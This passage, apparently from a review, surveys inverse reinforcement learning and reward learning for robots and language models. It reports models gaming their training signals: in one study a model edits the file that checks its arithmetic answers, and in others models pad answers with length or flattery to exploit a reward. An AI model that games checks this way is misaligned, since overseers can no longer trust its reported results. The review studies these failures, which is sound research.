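In this case, averaging is more cautious than unrestricted minimax regret, under which the robot takes D once in eleven trips however unlikely reward 1 is. But averaging is much less cautious if the prior is badly wrong. A robot that starts by assigning reward 1 a probability of 99% still assigns it 97% after the four trips, and it takes D every time.

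Brown and colleagues offer a compromise called BROIL, which combines the average return with the average over only the worst cases, known as the conditional value at risk. Suppose the robot gives reward 1 a probability of 92% and reward 2 a probability of 8%. The average return is 0.92 for D and 0.908 for A, so a robot that considers only the average takes D. But in the worst 5% of cases, D earns 0 and A earns 0.9, so a robot that gives these cases enough weight prefers A.

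The designer chooses how much weight to give the worst cases. Brown and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum cleaner can be less careful about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They also warn that a car that considers only the worst cases might never merge onto a busy motorway. In small environments, linear programming can find the best policy for whatever weight the designer chooses.

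This balance is easier to interpret than PAGAR's tolerance, but the result still depends on the prior. If the prior treats C and D alike, the robot has no better basis for choosing between them when A and B are blocked. A designer who knows that robots often break things near windows can include that in the prior, but that knowledge comes from the designer, not from the four trips.

### Reward centroids

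*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a prior giving every reward the same probability still favours some policies over others before the expert has done anything. Suppose one door leads to a room with one thing to do and another leads to a room with two. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the second door is more likely to be the better choice, because the expert can pick the better of the two things.

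They therefore construct priors under which every policy that fits the assumed kind of expert is equally likely in the demonstration environment. They call the average of all the rewards that fit the expert the centroid. Under these priors, the centroid has a simple formula and, after rescaling, depends only on what the expert did.

| Assumed expert | Average reward for action a in a state the expert visits |
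|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Maximises causal entropy | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a \| s), minus the log-probability of the expert's most common action |

The second row restates the expert's policy, just like the free scores in the first kitchen example. Averaging over everything the demonstrations leave open therefore gives the most local reward again. In the kitchen, the algorithm replaces zero probabilities with a small positive number before taking logarithms, so C and D have the same low score.

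Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this reward can fail in new environments, which is the problem that AIRL's restrictions address. They defend it on the grounds that someone with no basis for such restrictions can do no better on average. But this defence depends on their choice of prior, and a prior that is neutral in the old environment may not be neutral in the new one.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the idea in 10 by 10 grids. In the new environment, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction. The learned policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, much like a policy designed to match the expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible. As at the junction, that is right only if the expert cared about the actions themselves and not where they led. The tests show how the method behaves, but they don't measure how often it gives people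 what they want. So far, the method works only in environments small enough to list every state.

### Knowing when the demonstrations are not enough

Both approaches always produce a policy, even when the data contain very little information. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calculates how large the loss could still be under the policy with the best worst case. If that loss is too large for the intended use, the designer knows that the robot needs more information or that the guarantee will have to be weaker.

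In one example, a learner has to estimate how much Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The true difference in value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit give differences between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64, twice as much. Even with the robust estimate, the learner still can't tell from the feedback which way of driving Alice prefers.

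This calculation assumes that the true reward is in the set. If the expert is less competent than the tolerance allows, or the rewards leave out a feature that matters, the real loss can be larger than the calculated maximum.

The remaining uncertainty can also help decide what to ask the expert next. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses an environment for the next demonstration where even the robot's best policy would have a high average regret under its current beliefs. This avoids using demonstrations to resolve uncertainty that makes no difference to any good policy. In the kitchen, the method would favour blocking routes A and B and asking the expert to carry the cup again. If the expert cares about the vase, the robot would then learn more about C and D from a single trip by route C than from another thousand trips with every route open.

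## Do the same limits appear when language models learn from demonstrations?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on prompts paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. These answers are demonstrations, and the expert who wrote them may be a person or a stronger model.

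*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model to predict the expert's next token in each state, which is behavioural cloning.

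### Known dynamics, many good answers

In one respect, text is easier than robotics. Each action simply adds a token to the end, so researchers know the dynamics exactly and don't need a simulator. The rule is also the same for every prompt, so a learned reward can't fail in the way it did when someone swapped the destinations at the junction. (In a conversation, the user's replies are part of the environment too, and those are much harder to predict.)

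Reward shaping also does little harm here. If we assume a noisy expert and no discounting, and add up the identification formula over all the tokens of an answer y to a prompt x, the shaping terms cancel and leave

return of y = λ log P(y | x) + V(x)

where P(y | x) is the expert's probability of writing y, and V(x) depends only on the prompt. Every reward that fits the expert therefore ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order. But as with the free scores in the first kitchen example, that order is just how likely the expert is to write each answer, so a good answer that the expert would never write comes last.

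This matters more for text because most prompts have many acceptable answers and a dataset usually contains only one of them. Suppose an expert who is asked how to treat red wine on a carpet recommends salt three times out of four and soda water otherwise. White vinegar would also work, but bleach would ruin the carpet. These four answers correspond to the four kitchen routes. A dataset with one answer per prompt wouldn't include both salt and soda water, so the model would have to work out the alternatives from other prompts.

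*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, gives two reasons to learn a reward instead of only copying the demonstrated answers. The losses from copying, known as behavioural cloning, can grow with the square of the answer's length, and a learned reward lets a model depart from the demonstrations while still following the expert's intent. The second reason holds only if the reward has captured that intent.

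### Two ways to match the expert

Sun and van der Schaar compare two measures of the difference between the expert's distribution of answers, d_E, and the model's, d_π:

forward KL = Σ d_E log(d_E / d_π)

reverse KL = Σ d_π log(d_π / d_E)

Minimising the forward KL is the same as maximising the average log-probability of the expert's answers, which is what fine-tuning does. The forward KL penalises the model for giving low probability to anything the expert writes, so the model tends to spread its probability widely. The reverse KL penalises it for writing anything the expert wouldn't, so the model tends to concentrate on a few typical answers. The table shows both measures for the carpet example.

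| Model's advice | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always salt | Infinite | 0.29 |
| Salt, soda water and vinegar equally often | 0.54 | Infinite |
| Salt, soda water and bleach equally often | 0.54 | Infinite |

The forward KL tolerates both vinegar and bleach, while the reverse KL forbids both.

The expert's probabilities are unknown, so minimising the reverse KL requires a discriminator. Its log-odds serve as the reward for a whole answer, as they did for single steps in AIRL. Sun and van der Schaar train one discriminator and then leave it fixed, to avoid the heavy computation and instability of adversarial training.

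### A classifier that recognises the writer

A discriminator learns to tell who wrote an answer, not how good it is. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a much smaller model wrote the other answers, a favourite verb or formatting habit may identify the writer more easily than quality does. Sun and van der Schaar expect this problem to be worse if the comparison answers come from a fine-tuned model. Those answers are closer to the expert's in quality, so the remaining differences are more likely to be stylistic.

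They therefore leave the expert's own answers out of the classifier's training data:

1. Fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations.
2. Collect answers from the initial model and from the fine-tuned one.
3. Train a classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's.
4. For a new prompt, generate several answers with the fine-tuned model and return the one with the highest score.

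Both sets of answers share the initial model's habits, so the classifier has to rely on what fine-tuning changed. This removes only some surface differences. If GPT-4 writes long answers, the fine-tuned model has probably learned to do so too, and the classifier may still reward length. An ideal classifier would recover the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which developers can already calculate. That ratio can't contain anything about the expert that fine-tuning missed, so any benefit comes from amplifying the changes fine-tuning made.

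Sun and van der Schaar tested this on two sets of prompts, one about avoiding harm and one about being helpful, with GPT-4's answers as demonstrations. Their classifier chose better answers than classifiers trained directly on the demonstrations. They also compared it with a reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the answers chosen by one method to be better than those chosen by another.

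| Comparison | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against fine-tuning alone | 67.7% / 14.7% / 17.6% | 93.2% / 3.9% / 2.9% |
| Preference reward against fine-tuning alone | 48.6% / 26.0% / 25.4% | 94.3% / 3.6% / 2.1% |
| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42.2% / 35.1% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 29.8% / 38.3% |

The demonstration reward did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. Fine-tuning alone showed a similar split, scoring higher than GPT-4's own answers on harmlessness, where there are few kinds of good answer, but lower on helpfulness, where there are many. These scores should be treated with some caution because GPT-4 was both the judge and the source of the demonstrations, and it may rate text like its own more highly.

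### Rewards for length and punctuation

*Limitation Learning* (Kasmanoff and Zalkikar, 2025), a very small experiment, gives an example of a reward based on form. It trained GAIL on lines from films, with replies of at most five tokens. The discriminator gave some of its highest rewards to replies with a few words and a question mark, such as "ok what ?", and some of its lowest to replies of question marks alone. It had learned that a reply should contain words and punctuation. In a test on random tokens, it also gave high rewards to a few nonsensical replies.

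Larger models have the same problem with length. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) built a classifier that uses only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-5.1's answers as demonstrations and trained a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model on the classifier's reward.

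With a fixed classifier, the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The model came to outscore the expert by writing too much. By the end, the classifier scored a random expert answer above a random model answer only 7.6% of the time. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of the original model, excluding ties.

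| Training after fine-tuning | Length included | Length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Classifier updated as the model changes | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone scored 79.0%, so training on the fixed reward made the model worse. Updating the classifier solved the problem, but so did removing length from the features, a choice the researchers made rather than one learned from the demonstrations.

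As with GAIL, the updated classifier could barely tell the expert's answers from the model's by the end, so it would be hard to reuse. A fixed classifier would be easier to reuse, but a model can exploit it. Sun and van der Schaar's classifier was also fixed, but it only chose among answers that the fine-tuned model had already written, which limits exploitation.

The method also did worse on a different model, Gemma, scoring 61.8%. Training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no demonstrations in the reward, reached 75.9%.

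### Style is easier to copy than correctness

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared what a discriminator and an automatic test each contribute. One task was to fix bugs in short programs, with human programmers' fixes as demonstrations. A model trained only on the discriminator's reward learned to make small edits, as people do, but didn't fix more bugs. Every demonstration shows how large an edit is, but not why it works.

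A model trained only on test results fixed many more bugs but tended to rewrite the whole program. Damani and colleagues then multiplied this reward by the discriminator's, so that an answer received no reward unless it passed the tests. This raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. The tests accept any working program, including ones no programmer has written, so they provide the information about acceptable alternatives that the demonstrations lack. The discriminator narrows the choice to fixes that look human, which helps a programmer who wants small edits but also penalises good rewrites.

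Demonstrations were more useful when the test was faulty. In another task, a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also change the file that checked its answers. Models trained on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1% and raised the share of puzzles actually solved from 20% to 60%, even though one demonstration in ten contained cheating. Damani and colleagues think that once the model cheated often, the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign that the model had written the answer. It could treat a harmless new habit the same way.

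Imitation can sometimes improve correctness too. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) presents a method that trains a critic to compare expert answers with the model's. It reports that the method performs nearly as well as training with an automatic checker on a number puzzle, and better than other methods without a checker in mathematics and poetry. So the failure on bug fixing isn't a general limit, and a critic that can judge whether an answer is right may learn more than one that judges only its form.

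### What does the reward correlate with?

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a discriminator by using a version of IQ-Learn. For each of the expert's tokens, it minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ(log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′))²

where v is a learned estimate of a state's long-run value. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the policy and v, so the second term keeps the implied rewards small and ties each token to the value of the text that can follow. With λ at zero, only fine-tuning remains.

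The method gave small improvements in summarising, translation and mathematics, often with more varied answers. Training the model on text it had generated made its answers even more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't delete a token, so it has no way to practise recovering from a mistake.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the implied reward agreed with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was up to 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics. The measures for summaries and translations count overlap with a reference text, so they also reward resemblance to a demonstration. They attribute the low correlation for mathematics to its scoring, which accepts any working that leads to the right number.

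### Reconstructing a model's training reward

Researchers can also use IRL to infer the reward behind an already trained model, treating that model as the expert. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing non-toxic text from after training with toxic text from before it. The recovered rewards identified toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing.

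These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the original reward. The recovered rewards even matched the labels slightly better than the original reward did, so high accuracy doesn't show that the two are the same. Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards with similarly good accuracy for the smaller model, some of which mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They see this variety as useful because a developer can choose among the rewards. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model was trained to do.

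Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. On helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity, the average reward ranked the trained model's answer above the untrained model's about 73% of the time, and a model eight times larger barely improved this. In the toxicity task, a reward learned from the first fifth of the data worked poorly for training, because the model trained on it avoided toxic words by repeating itself, changing the subject or breaking off. With more data, the learned reward worked about as well as the original.

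The uncertainty in the reward correlated almost perfectly with distance from the training data (0.989). This is largely built into the method, because the reward is a weighted sum of features, and uncertainty in the weights has a larger effect when the features are extreme. An auditor can still use the uncertainty to identify unfamiliar prompts, but not to determine the right reward for them.

### What preferences add

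Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper without experiments, point out that when the data contain no negative examples, everything outside the expert's behaviour is only implicitly negative. Preferences supply explicit ones. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt, usually both from the model, and picks the better one. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that

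P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂))

In the carpet example, if annotators prefer vinegar to bleach 95% of the time, vinegar's reward is higher by log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94. If they are evenly split between vinegar and salt, the two get the same reward. Vinegar therefore gets a higher reward than bleach, although no expert recommended either, and it loses no reward for being unusual. This works only if the model suggests both vinegar and bleach and the annotators know what bleach does to a carpet.

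Labelling the expert's answer as "preferred" and the model's as "rejected" doesn't have the same effect, because nobody has judged whether the model's answer was worse. Wiliński and colleagues used such pairs to train their original model with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward. The trained model won 46.9% of comparisons with the original. After fine-tuning, the same method reached 82.0%. Sun and van der Schaar, however, found that pairs of this kind worked better than real preferences on both of their tasks.

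Real preferences also have gaps. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that the usual methods learn only the difference between two answers. An annotator who has to choose between two harmful answers will pick one, but the choice doesn't show that either is acceptable. Their method scores each answer separately and treats rejected answers as negative demonstrations. They report better results than the Bradley-Terry method. However, a rejected answer may be good, as when an annotator only slightly prefers salt to vinegar, and the method would still treat vinegar as an example of what to avoid.

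Preference rewards can also fail on answers unlike those that people compared, and training on the reward can lead the model to write such answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that standard preference rewards often favour long answers or flattering phrases, and that models learn to exploit this. Wiliński and colleagues found the same shortcut in a reward learned from demonstrations.

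Yang and colleagues split the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts. Only one part can affect the reward, and it has an information limit like VAIL's. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the reward model is trained to remove whatever in that part helps the prediction. The resulting rewards depended less on length and flattery, and models trained with them did better in mathematics and dialogue. But if longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps to predict the labels, so training favours keeping it in the part that sets the reward. The labels alone don't show whether annotators liked the length itself or the extra information that came with it.
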